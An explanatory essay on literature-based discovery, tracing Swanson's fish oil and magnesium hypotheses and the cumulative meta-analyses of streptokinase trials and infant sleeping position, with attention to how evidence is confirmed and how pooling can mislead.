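# How Much Research Progress Can Come from Existing Literature Alone

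## What it means to make progress from published work alone

Literature synthesis means finding, pooling or linking published results to reach a conclusion that no single publication states, without making new measurements. Scientists do a little of it whenever they write a review or notice that a result from a neighbouring field explains one of their own. It became a subject of study in 1986, when Don Swanson of the University of Chicago argued that some conclusions follow from published work although nobody has drawn them, and called these "undiscovered public knowledge". Swanson's best-known examples are in medicine, an unusual field for someone with his background. He had a doctorate in theoretical physics and worked as a physicist until 1963, then became a professor and dean at Chicago's library school (Basu, 2020, *Remembering Don Swanson*).

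Researchers in the field that followed, literature-based discovery, look for new hypotheses by linking published findings. For most of the field's history, they were a few specialists in computing and library science. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have drawn wider interest to the field because developers train them on a large share of everything in print. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models trained on so much text had not made more discoveries by connecting findings in it.

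The essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* describes imaginary scientists in windowless laboratories who learn about the outside world only from a library of papers. Real scientists also talk to colleagues and notice things during experiments, and much of that is never published. The imaginary scientists lack that information, but they could read far more than any real scientist does.

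### How published knowledge goes undiscovered

The idea that a published fact can be unknown predates Swanson's essay. Wilson (1977), in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, pointed out that part of the public stock of knowledge "may be known to no one at all". A century-old discovery still belongs to the record even if nobody alive has looked at it.

Sometimes a finding goes unused because nobody reads the paper. *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), by Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for searching research, estimates that there are around 100 million papers and lists obscure journals and foreign languages among the reasons papers go unread. Other papers are easy to find but are published too early. *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023), in the magazine Works in Progress, describes papers that attract little attention at first and many citations years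 later. Some neglected papers are just bad, as Elicit concedes.

Poor indexing hides other published information. Bawden (2004), in *Forgotten and Undiscovered Knowledge*, recalled a comparison of ways to look up chemical hazards. One important piece of information turned up only in an out-of-date printed reference book that had survived largely by chance.

The cause that interested Swanson most was specialization. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, argue that scientists cope with a growing literature by dividing into specialties, and that a specialty which grows too large divides again. Each specialty stays small enough for its members to manage, but the number of specialties rises, and the number of possible links between them rises faster. Doubling the specialties from 100 to 200, for example, roughly quadruples the pairs that somebody would have to compare,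 from 4,950 to 19,900. A finding in one specialty can then complete an argument in another without anyone noticing, even if every paper involved has plenty of readers, because the papers are read by different people.

Swanson and Smalheiser call two literatures complementary if reading them together yields something useful that neither contains alone. They call them noninteractive if neither cites the other and later authors have seldom or never cited the two together. Anyone can check citations, but no search can rule out that somebody saw the connection years ago and never wrote it down. "New" in this field therefore means absent from print, which is a weaker claim than that nobody had thought of it.

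### Four activities, and what each leaves to the laboratory

Retrieval recovers an established result that others forgot or ignored. In 1866, Gregor Mendel published the pea-crossing experiments that founded genetics, but biologists took almost no notice until around 1900. Bawden reports several suggested reasons, including distrust of Mendel as a monk and amateur, and confusion over his use of mathematics. In principle, a retrieved result needs no new experiment because the measurement already exists, but whoever finds it has to judge whether the old method was sound.

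Pooling, which statisticians call meta-analysis, combines the results of several studies of the same question. Ten trials of a drug may each enrol too few patients to show whether it saves lives, even though the ten together have enough. The pooled result can count as knowledge without a new experiment if the investigators ran their trials well and any unpublished trials would not change the answer.

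Linking joins findings about separate questions, usually from separate specialties. Swanson, for example, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder that affects the fingers and toes. Nobody had yet measured whether it did. A conclusion reached by linking remains a hypothesis until somebody runs the experiment.

Finally, a researcher can reason or calculate beyond what is in print. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. Such predictions still need to be checked by observation. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet does not exist. A mathematical proof, by contrast, can be checked by reasoning alone, because the theorem holds if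 every step is correct.

These activities overlap. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues give the example of doctors' reports on individual patients, which are often too different to combine in a meta-analysis. Still, several independent reports of the same effect should count for more than one. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, gives a more detailed list of what can be hidden in a literature, including refutations. A forgotten paper may show that a current hypothesis is wrong, in which case reading it makes a planned experiment unnecessary.

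### The ABC model

Most attempts to link separate literatures follow Swanson's ABC model. One literature links A to B, another links B to C, and the untested link from A to C becomes the hypothesis.

In 1990, Swanson published a case with a particularly simple chain. Arginine (A) is an amino acid in ordinary food. Researchers had shown that infusing it makes the body release growth hormone (B), and growth hormone raises blood levels of another hormone, somatomedin C (C). Swanson inferred that taking arginine by mouth might raise somatomedin C. According to Swanson and Smalheiser, the inference led medical researchers to propose a clinical trial.

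Such a chain could fail in several ways. The experiments infused arginine, but the hypothesis is about swallowing it, and digestion might remove the effect. The increase in growth hormone might be too small or too brief to matter. A can also affect C through a second route that has the opposite effect. Swanson and Smalheiser found an example in indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug. Clinical and epidemiological evidence suggested that it might protect against Alzheimer's disease, while an indirect link they found in the literature suggested that it might worsen patients' cognitive problems. They therefore treat a completed chain as a reason to investigate the link between A and C rather than as proof of it.

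The published links may be wrong. If two links each have an independent 70% chance of being correct, the chance that both are correct is only 49%. Even if both are correct, the effect may not carry through from one end of the chain to the other.

A search for such chains can start from one end or from both, and *EpiphaNet* (Cohen, Whitfield and colleagues, 2010) describes both modes. An open search starts with only the problem. Someone who wanted to raise somatomedin C would collect the papers about it and list what those papers connect it with, including growth hormone. They would then go through the papers on each listed item, looking for substances that nobody has yet mentioned together with somatomedin C. Arginine would come up, along with many others. If the first step yields 100 intermediate terms and each leads to 100 substances, the searcher has 10,000 paths to sort.

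A closed search starts with a suspected link between two topics, such as arginine and somatomedin C, and looks for B terms that the two sets of papers share. This is a much smaller job than an open search. It can show how the link might work, but the suspicion has to come from somewhere else.

Some of the field's vocabulary is misleading. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, notes that Arrowsmith, the program Swanson and Smalheiser built, offers the two modes as "hypothesis generation" and "hypothesis testing". The "testing" consists of finding more literature that supports the idea. Bekhuis is clear that validation still requires independent experiments, such as clinical trials.

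### Levels of confirmation

"Confirmed" can therefore mean very different things, and claims of success are hard to compare until one knows which of them applies.

| Level | What has happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Judged plausible | Experts have read the hypothesis and think it could be true | Whether it is true |
| Mentioned in later papers | Other authors have since written about A and C together | Whether they tested the link, and what they found |
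| Confirmed in cells or materials | A laboratory test produced the predicted effect | Whether the effect appears in patients or in working devices |
| Confirmed in a controlled trial | Patients who received the treatment did better than a comparison group | How large the effect is, and whether further trials agree |
| Adopted in practice | Doctors or engineers use the result | Whether the evidence justified adopting it |

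The levels do not always come in this order. Doctors sometimes adopt a treatment before anyone has run a proper trial, and patients can receive a drug based on a mechanism, with little laboratory work in between. The table does not apply to mathematical results, since a correct proof is enough to establish them.

Mentions in later papers cause the most trouble because they are so easy to count. Developers of search programs often rely on time-slicing, which means giving a method only the papers up to a certain date and checking its predictions against later ones. A prediction usually counts as a success if two terms that had never appeared together begin to do so. Elicit objects that most such pairs are trivial or noise, like "diabetes" with "blood sugar", and that a shared mention is not a discovery. A simple count would also score a success if a later paper mentioned the two terms together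 to report that a treatment had failed.

### Hit rate and lift

The hit rate is the share of tested candidates that the test confirms. If a program lists ten drugs for a disease and three of them work when a laboratory tests all ten on cells, the hit rate in cells is 30%. Whether that is good depends on the hit rate of candidates picked at random or by a simple rule. If 1 in 50 random drugs (2%) works in the same test, the program's hit rate is 15 times as high, a ratio called the lift.

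Ten tests are too few to estimate the lift precisely, though. With 3 successes, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so even if the 2% is exact, the lift could be anywhere between 3 and 33.

How much progress a method seems to make also depends on what it is compared with. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program on 3.3 million materials science abstracts and used it to rank materials by their statistical closeness to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* reports that the 50 top-ranked materials were on average 8 times as likely as a random material to become the subject of thermoelectric research within five years. They were 3 times as likely as a random material with a non-zero band gap in simulations, an electronic property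 that suggests thermoelectric potential. The lower number is probably more useful, since a chemist could have applied the band gap filter without reading any abstracts. Both numbers measure whether researchers went on to study the materials, not whether the materials worked.

A high hit rate is also easy to get by proposing obvious things. Smalheiser and colleagues give the example of dexamethasone, a steroid. If it helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids may well help too, but nobody will find that suggestion very interesting. The further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the less likely it is to be true, other things being equal. Lift partly corrects for this. If half of all obvious candidates work, no list of them can have a lift above 2. If only 1 in 1,000 surprising candidates works, a list on which 1 in 50 works has a lift of 20, though 49 in 50 of its candidates still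 fail.

Both figures require a count of the failures, which the field's early record mostly lacks. Smalheiser and colleagues estimate that Swanson's group and a few others published roughly 25 specific hypotheses, and report that experiments have confirmed some of them. They don't report how many of the 25 were tested, so a hit rate can't be calculated. A hit rate also depends on who chose what to test. If a program lists 1,000 drugs and a pharmacologist picks ten to test in the laboratory, three successes in ten are the joint result of the program and the pharmacologist, and the program's own hit rate remains unknown.

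## Swanson's hypotheses on fish oil and magnesium

In 1986 Swanson proposed that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease. During an attack, which cold usually sets off, the small arteries of the fingers narrow until blood stops flowing. The condition is called primary when it occurs on its own and secondary when it accompanies another illness, such as scleroderma, which hardens the skin. Swanson and Smalheiser later explained that Swanson had found the fish oil connection by accident. Swanson then searched for other pairs of literatures with the same structure, which led to a 1988 paper on magnesium and migraine.

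### The argument for fish oil

According to Cohen and colleagues, Swanson found a few reports that people with Raynaud's had unusually viscous blood and unusually stiff red cells. Thicker blood flows more slowly, and red cells have to bend to pass through the narrowest vessels, so both changes would slow the flow through a cold finger. Two other possible causes were the clumping of platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, and excessive constriction of the vessels. A substance that thinned the blood, kept platelets from clumping or relaxed the vessels might therefore reduce attacks.

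The rest comes from research on diet and heart disease. *Literature-Related Discovery* (Kostoff, Block and colleagues, 2007) describes a sharp rise in papers on fish oil and circulation from the late 1970s. In 1978, for example, Dyerberg and colleagues noted that Inuit had high levels of eicosapentaenoic acid (EPA), a fatty acid found in fish oil, and that they had few heart attacks and tended to bleed. Biochemists explained that platelets normally turn another fatty acid, arachidonic acid, into a form of thromboxane that makes them clump and narrows blood vessels. Platelets turn EPA into a different form, which does not make them clump. Other researchers had found that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.

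Fish oil changed the blood in ways that ought to help people with Raynaud's, but nobody had said so in print. In *Two Medical Literatures that are Logically but not Bibliographically Connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil and blood with 34 on how similar blood changes might relieve Raynaud's. The two groups contained virtually no references to each other, other papers did not cite them together, and they had no pattern of shared references or index terms that could have led a searcher from one to the other. Swanson had matched them by trial and error, and warned that a systematic method for finding such pairs might be unusually hard to devise.

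### How new the link was

Kostoff and colleagues doubt that so many people studied fish oil and blood viscosity without one of them thinking of Raynaud's. They point to a 1984 paper by Woodcock and colleagues, *Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease*. Peripheral vascular disease is a broad term for circulation problems outside the heart and brain, and most of the hospital websites that Kostoff and colleagues checked list Raynaud's under it. They call the link between fish oil and Raynaud's an incremental discovery at best, and blame the apparent gap in the literature on poor indexing and on searches that left out synonyms for Raynaud's.

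Applying Woodcock's result to Raynaud's still required an inference, though a much smaller one than talk of two unconnected literatures suggests. Woodcock's patients had arterial disease, which usually means that fatty deposits have permanently narrowed the arteries. In primary Raynaud's, the arteries are generally healthy between attacks and close in spasm during them. Thinner blood might therefore help Woodcock's patients but do little for people with Raynaud's.

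Small and Garfield (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, raised a similar doubt about the citations. Swanson had looked for direct citations and for links through a single intermediate paper. Small and Garfield suggested that a third group of papers, on blood, might connect the two literatures through a longer chain. If so, the literatures only appeared unconnected because Swanson's search stopped after two steps.

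### The fish oil trial

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College tested fish oil on 32 patients in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned the patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or an olive oil placebo, and neither patients nor investigators knew who was taking which. The daily dose of fish oil contained 3.96 grams of EPA and 2.64 grams of DHA, a related fatty acid. The investigators examined everyone at the start and after 6, 12 and 17 weeks. All the patients took olive oil for the last five weeks.

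At each visit the researchers measured blood pressure and blood flow in the fingers, in room air and in water baths from 40°C down to 10°C. They used a stopwatch to time how long blood flow and pressure in the finger took to cease, which they counted as the onset of an attack. In the fish oil group the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes at six weeks (p = 0.04). But this compares the group with its own starting point, and people can do better on a second test for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

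The comparison with olive oil is more informative. Among patients with primary Raynaud's who had an attack in the first test, attacks could not be induced at the 6-week or 12-week visit in 5 of the 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 on olive oil. The published p-value for this difference is 0.05, but Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for such small counts, gives about 0.16, so chance is a more plausible explanation than the published value suggests. Finger blood pressure in the 10°C bath is better evidence, as it was 32 mm Hg higher in patients with primary Raynaud's on fish oil than in those on olive oil (p = 0.02).

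DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah concluded that fish oil improves tolerance of cold in primary but not in secondary Raynaud's. The conclusion about secondary Raynaud's is weak because the study had too few patients with that form to rule out a useful benefit. The comparison of attacks used 20 patients with primary Raynaud's, which leaves at most 12 with the secondary form, split between two groups.

No larger trial of fish oil for Raynaud's seems to have followed, so the best-known success of literature-based discovery depends on one trial of 32 people. Its main results came from a laboratory cold test rather than a count of attacks in daily life.

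### Whether Swanson prompted the trial

In a letter printed under the same title as Small and Garfield's, Swanson (1989) cited the Albany trial as support for the idea that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. Swanson did not claim to have prompted the trial, though the dates make it just possible. The Albany group reported its first results in April 1988, and each patient took part for 17 weeks, so the trial must have been under way by early December 1987, a little over a year after Swanson's paper.

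However, Kremer could have reached the same idea another way. *Polyunsaturated fatty acids* (Navarini, Afeltra and colleagues, 2017) lists trials that Kremer led on rheumatoid arthritis. In the first, in 1985, 17 patients followed a modified diet with 1.8 grams of EPA a day, and after 12 weeks they had less morning stiffness and fewer tender joints. A second, in 1987, used a higher dose. Kremer's group therefore had experience with fish oil before Swanson wrote about it, and specialists in rheumatic disease see many patients with Raynaud's. The stated reason for the Raynaud's trial was also broader than Swanson's argument about viscosity. It was that these fatty acids, among other effects, improve how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood.

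The trial most likely grew out of the arthritis work, which matters for judging how much Swanson's synthesis contributed to medicine. If Kremer's group would have run the trial anyway, Swanson correctly predicted its result but saved doctors little or no time in obtaining it.

### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson's 1988 paper took the same approach with more links, describing eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. One kind involves cortical spreading depression, a slow wave of disturbed activity that crosses the surface of the brain. According to *Magnesium in headache* (2011), a book chapter, magnesium deficiency promotes this wave and other elements of migraine, including excessive clumping of platelets and changes in the release of chemical signals between nerve cells. *The Role of Magnesium in Neurological Disorders* adds that magnesium blocks a receptor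 involved in both pain and spreading depression, and that several teams have measured low magnesium in people with migraine.

An argument with eleven routes is stronger than one with a single route, because only one of them has to be right. If each had an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be about 69%. The routes are not really independent, since they all assume that people with migraine are short of magnesium or would benefit from more of it, but the hypothesis does not depend on any one paper being correct.

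Unlike fish oil and Raynaud's, magnesium and migraine had already been directly linked in print. Swanson's *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011) reviews the earlier reports, which the 1988 paper had also cited. K. H. Simon claimed, in six sentences of a 1967 book on the pharmacology of magnesium, to have stopped migraine attacks with an injection of magnesium glutamate. In 1973 H. Vosgerau reported quick relief in ten patients who received similar injections. That article had the German words for migraine and magnesium in its title but was cited twice in the next fifteen years. In separate 1985 papers, Altura discussed how magnesium might act against migraine by countering calcium, and Jain and colleagues measured magnesium in migraine patients' blood and spinal fluid.

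Swanson's work was therefore partly retrieval, and it seems to have drawn attention to earlier papers. In the ten years after 1988, the papers by Vosgerau, Altura and Jain received 14, 28 and 15 citations, all but two of them from articles that also cited Swanson. Swanson guessed that Vosgerau's report had been neglected because nobody in 1973 could say how magnesium might affect migraine, and that the eleven connections supplied possible answers. But the report was weak evidence, because its ten patients had no comparison group and migraine attacks also end without treatment.

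To see how common such neglected reports are, Swanson paired randomly chosen substances with randomly chosen diseases and added magnesium and migraine as a benchmark. Swanson searched papers from 1965 to 1987 for 846 pairs, and counted a report as neglected if at most five articles dealt with the pair and at most five papers had cited the report before 1988. Fourteen articles met both conditions, eight of them from the random pairs, including reports on lithium and lung cancer. Swanson had planned to trace what happened to these ideas after 1988 but could not finish the project because of ill health. The count shows that neglected reports can be found with almost no guidance on where to look, but it doesn't measure how many are correct.

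### The magnesium trials

Researchers have tested magnesium far more than fish oil. In *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996), 81 patients who averaged 3.6 attacks a month took either 600 milligrams of magnesium a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. In the last four weeks, patients on magnesium had 41.6% fewer attacks than before treatment, while those on placebo had 15.8% fewer. For a typical patient, the difference is a little under one attack a month.

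Other trials did not find an effect. *Magnesium in Migraine Prophylaxis* (2018), a systematic review, covers five placebo-controlled trials. Of the two with the strongest designs, one found significantly fewer attacks with magnesium and the other did not. Of the three weaker trials, two found a significant benefit. The reviewers graded the evidence C, or "possibly effective".

A meta-analysis with looser criteria found a much more favourable result. *Effects of Intravenous and Oral Magnesium on Reducing Migraine* (2016) pools 21 trials. Ten of them, with 789 participants, tested oral magnesium as a preventive. The odds ratio for the frequency of attacks was 0.20, meaning that the odds of a poor outcome with magnesium were a fifth of those in the comparison groups. This effect is very large and hard to reconcile with the split between the two strongest trials. Some of the pooled trials did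 not randomize patients properly, which often exaggerates benefits. The other eleven trials tested magnesium infusions during an attack, also with favourable results. They are closer to what Simon and Vosgerau had tried than to the long-term prevention that most discussions of Swanson's hypothesis are about.

In 2012 the American Academy of Neurology and the American Headache Society rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine, one grade higher than the 2018 review did. The Academy has since retired that guideline, but because of safety concerns about butterbur, a herbal remedy it also covered. In November 2025 Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, published a protocol, or plan, for a new review, *Magnesium supplementation for migraine prophylaxis* (2025). The review will compare magnesium with placebo and with the usual drugs, in both children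 and adults. The protocol contains no results, so 37 years after Swanson's paper reviewers were still preparing to assess whether the hypothesis is right.

### What became of the other hypotheses

Accounts of Swanson's record tend to overstate the evidence. Bekhuis wrote in 2006 that clinical researchers had independently validated much of the work. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* states that clinical trials later validated the hypotheses on fish oil, magnesium and irregular heartbeat in athletes, and cites four publications. Only one of the four, the Albany fish oil study, is a clinical trial. Another, by Gordon and Lindsay, describes a computer-aided literature search that arrived at fish oil again. In the other two, Gallai and colleagues measured magnesium levels in young people with migraine, and Mont, Elosua and Brugada reviewed research on endurance sport and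 heart rhythm.

In 2006, Swanson linked endurance training to atrial fibrillation, an irregular and often rapid heartbeat, and proposed inflammation as the connection. Observational studies do find more atrial fibrillation among people with long careers in endurance sport, but they don't show that inflammation is responsible. Other factors, such as changes in the size of the heart's chambers, could also explain the higher rate.

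The arginine hypothesis of 1990 got as far as a proposal for a clinical trial, which does not confirm it. The warning about indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease, which Swanson developed with Smalheiser, was later taken up in computing research. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* names it as one of three classic hypotheses and sets out to "validate" them. Here "validate" means showing that a program can rebuild the links from older papers, which it can do equally well whether a hypothesis is true or false.

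Bekhuis also lists a study of viruses as potential weapons, which shows that the method can be used for more than finding treatments. The study's useful result is a list of viruses to watch, and nobody could responsibly confirm it by experiment.

### Whether Swanson had a head start

Swanson had Raynaud's and frequent migraines, and he was a lifelong runner with chronic atrial fibrillation. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* takes these details from a memoir by Smalheiser and concludes that Swanson did not get the hypotheses from the literature alone, because personal experience helped him choose the questions. Drawing on later work by Kostoff and colleagues, the essay describes the method as a way to gather evidence for an existing hunch.

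The reply is that it doesn't matter where a question comes from. Scientists in every field choose problems for personal reasons. Raynaud's disease was already known, and the evidence connecting it with fish oil was all in print, where anyone could check it. Swanson also didn't present the procedure as automatic. He wrote that even with the Arrowsmith program, picking out the plausible pathways takes human expertise and judgment. The objection would be much stronger if private experience had also supplied the answer, for instance if Swanson had already felt better on fish oil, but the essay does not allege that.

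The reply is a good defence of undiscovered public knowledge, since a conclusion can follow from published work however someone came to look for it. It is a weaker defence of the search method, because knowing where to look greatly reduces the work. Swanson counted 9,284 disease terms and 32,726 substance terms in the index of Medline, the main database of medical papers. They make about 304 million pairs. Someone who already has a disease in mind has only the 32,726 substance terms to check, and many of those are synonyms.

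Even then, the right substance may not stand out. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible partners by how many intermediate links they shared with each disease, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th for migraine. Kostoff and colleagues found fish oil near the top when they ranked substances by how much more often than usual they appear in the intermediate papers. A searcher who doesn't know the answer has no obvious way to tell which ranking to trust. Kostoff and colleagues also looked through about 270,000 phrases from Medline papers published from 1975 to 1985 and found roughly 130 potential treatments for Raynaud's, including fish oil, agar, guar gum and benzoic acid.

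## Pooling published trials on heart attacks and infant sleep

Only one small trial has tested fish oil for Raynaud's, so reading more papers cannot make the answer more certain. For many other medical questions, researchers have run many trials that nobody has pooled. Pooling them is the most reliable way to learn something new from the literature, because it needs no new experiment.

### How pooling works

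A meta-analysis normally starts with a systematic review. The reviewers decide in advance which studies count as evidence, search for all of them and extract the same figures from each. They then compare treated with untreated patients within each trial, so that a trial that enrolled very sick patients does not distort the comparison. Finally, they average the results, giving more weight to the more precise studies, which are mostly the larger ones.

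In the invented example below, each of five trials gives a drug to 200 patients and a placebo to another 200. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths on the drug. If the 95% confidence interval, in brackets, includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect.

| Trial | Deaths on drug | Deaths on placebo | Odds ratio in this trial | Odds ratio, all trials so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 30 | 0.77 (0.43–1.38) | 0.77 (0.43–1.38) |
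| 2 | 18 | 29 | 0.58 (0.31–1.09) | 0.68 (0.44–1.04) |
| 3 | 25 | 27 | 0.92 (0.51–1.64) | 0.75 (0.53–1.06) |
| 4 | 19 | 31 | 0.57 (0.31–1.05) | 0.70 (0.52–0.95) |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 0.70 (0.39–1.26) | 0.70 (0.54–0.92) |

None of the five trials is statistically significant on its own, but all five favor the drug. Together they show 108 deaths per 1,000 patients on the drug, compared with 147 on placebo. The last column is a cumulative meta-analysis, which recalculates the pooled result each time a new trial appears. Its interval first excludes 1 after the fourth trial. The fifth trial narrows the interval but hardly changes the estimate.

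This calculation assumes that the drug works equally well in every trial. A random-effects model drops that assumption and usually gives a wider interval when the trials' results disagree.

### Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks

Most heart attacks happen when a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart muscle. Streptokinase dissolves clots but can also cause serious bleeding, so doctors needed to know whether it saved lives overall. Between 1959 and 1988, researchers ran 33 trials of intravenous streptokinase. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) pooled them in chronological order. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the odds ratio for death was 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.92. The next 25 trials enrolled another 34,542 patients and barely changed the estimate.

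The Italian GISSI trial of 1986, with 11,712 patients, and the international ISIS-2 trial of 1988, with 17,187, account for most of those later patients. If about half of the 34,542 went without streptokinase, that is some 17,000 people. GISSI's planners assumed that 10% of untreated patients would die and that the drug would prevent a fifth of those deaths. On those figures, roughly 350 people in the later trials died because they did not receive a treatment that the pooled evidence already favoured. Far more patients outside the trials also went without it.

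A companion paper, *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials and recommendations* (Antman, Lau and colleagues, 1992), compared the pooled evidence with 30 years of advice in review articles and textbooks. According to the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, fewer than half of the experts recommended clot-dissolving drugs, even for specific kinds of patient, until 13 years after pooling could have shown that the drugs worked. The 1987 edition of the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still described the benefit as unproven.

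Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, went through two separate delays before most reviewers recommended them for routine use. Pooling the trials could have shown their benefit in 1976, but the first meta-analysis was not published until 1980. Most reviewers then took until 1986 to recommend the drugs, and further reading would not have shortened this second delay.

### Whether the answer was really there in 1973

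Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, dispute the 1973 date, partly because of repeated testing. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% threshold gives a false alarm one time in twenty. Testing again after each new batch of data raises the risk of at least one false alarm, to about 14% with five evenly spaced tests. Boesen and Gluud therefore used trial sequential analysis, which requires a more extreme result while the number of patients is still small. (The interval of 0.52 to 0.95 after the fourth invented trial would probably not pass.) They estimated that a firm conclusion needed about 8,600 patients, or fewer if the effect was very clear. By this standard, the evidence became conclusive in 1985, at the end of a German trial called ISAM, when GISSI was already under way.

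They also doubt that anyone should have pooled the early trials. Eight compared streptokinase with heparin, another drug that acts on clotting, while others used a placebo, a sugar solution or nothing. Some counted deaths at three weeks and others at six months. Many were unblinded, so doctors knew who was getting the drug. When Boesen and Gluud kept only the trials with a placebo or untreated comparison group, the result was barely significant even after GISSI, and became clear only with ISIS-2. They conclude that the two large trials were justified. Both work at the Copenhagen unit that developed trial sequential analysis, but the differences between the early trials are clear without that method.

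The later date also makes the experts look less slow. Most of them were persuaded in 1986, thirteen years after 1973, which by the stricter standard was almost as soon as the evidence was good enough. ISIS-2 found that streptokinase alone cut the odds of death from vascular causes by about 25%, so the 1973 estimate was about right, but that doesn't mean it was safe to rely on at the time.

Magnesium, this time injected after a heart attack, is the standard example of how pooling small trials can mislead. By 1991, the pooled results of seven small trials with about 1,300 patients suggested that it more than halved the odds of death. ISIS-4, a trial of 58,050 patients published in 1995, found no benefit.

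The ISIS-2 investigators had pooled the streptokinase trials in 1982 and again in 1985. The second time, they wrote that no plausible bias could explain the benefit, but they still thought a large trial was necessary to confirm it. Meta-analysis was new and many doctors distrusted it, so part of ISIS-2's contribution was evidence that doctors would believe.

### Infant sleeping position

In sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), a baby dies suddenly and an autopsy cannot explain why. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, traced the evidence on sleeping position and the advice that parents received. In 1944 a New York pathologist, Abramson, noticed that two-thirds of the babies whose deaths he attributed to suffocation had been lying face down, and a short campaign against front sleeping followed. A year later a paediatrician,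 Woolley, rejected the idea that front sleeping suffocated babies. Woolley had covered babies' faces with blankets or a rubber sheet, and the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under the rubber sheet.

Advice then reversed. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in its 1955 edition and on their fronts in 1956. Spock later argued that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit. Many authors repeated this untested argument, and some books favoured front sleeping until 1988.

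No one could ethically randomize babies to a sleeping position that might kill them, so the evidence comes almost entirely from case-control studies, which compare babies who died with similar babies who lived. Gilbert and colleagues screened 2,897 abstracts and found 40 usable studies. Pooling just the first two, from London in 1965 and Northern Ireland in 1970, showed that the odds of SIDS were 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their front as for those who slept on their back. The result was statistically significant, though the confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 7.47.

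Nobody published another study of the question between 1970 and 1986, although several investigators were collecting data on it. The researcher who did the Northern Irish study had doubts about his result, because it was significant for the position in which babies usually slept but not for the position in which parents found them. An American team reported that 85% of SIDS victims were face down and said this was normal, but gave no figures for living babies.

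The 1970 date is less secure than it looks. It depends on comparing front sleeping with back sleeping, and a reviewer who compared front sleeping with every other position, as some of the studies did, would have found no significant result until 1986. The London study's separate figures for back, side and front sleeping were also not published until 1972, and then only as a bar chart. Gilbert and colleagues got the exact numbers from the study's author, as a reviewer in 1970 would have had to do. Unpublished data therefore partly explain this famous failure to read the literature.

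Gilbert and colleagues based their estimate of the deaths on the SIDS rate in England and Wales in the year after the government's 1991 "Back to Sleep" campaign, when 0.6 of every 1,000 babies born died of SIDS after the first month of life. They assumed the rate would have been that low from 1974 onwards if parents had received the right advice. Actual deaths up to 1991 exceeded that level by 11,000, or nearly 12 a week. The researchers put the excess in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia at 50,000 or more.

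They call the British calculation crude. It attributes the whole difference to sleeping position and assumes that parents would have changed their habits at once. Still, SIDS fell by 50–70% in many countries as front sleeping declined, so the true number of deaths is very likely in the thousands for Britain alone. It is harder to say how many of those deaths a review could have prevented. Two studies with a lower limit of 1.15 might not have persuaded health officials in 1970, but they would have been a strong reason to publish the data that stayed in filing cabinets for another decade.

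### Bias and missing studies

The studies of infant sleep also contain a bias that pooling cannot remove, because adding more studies with the same bias only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. While doctors recommended front sleeping, the parents who followed the advice tended to be better off, and their babies were at lower risk of SIDS for other reasons. This made front sleeping look safer than it was. After the advice changed, the same bias exaggerated the risk. The pooled odds ratio for front sleeping was 2.95 in studies from before the change and 6.91 in studies from after it. Gilbert and colleagues call this bias the "healthy adopter" effect and warn that it could completely hide a smaller harm.

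Unpublished trials cause a similar problem. Suppose that researchers had run two more trials of the invented drug, each with 31 deaths on the drug and 27 on placebo, but had not published them. Pooling all seven trials gives an odds ratio of 0.83, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.03, which no longer shows a clear benefit.

Pooling also works only for questions that somebody has already studied. Reviewers could date the case for streptokinase to 1973 or 1985 only because doctors had been giving it to patients in trials since 1959. No meta-analysis could have connected fish oil to Raynaud's, because there were no trials to pool.

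### Systematic reviews by AI

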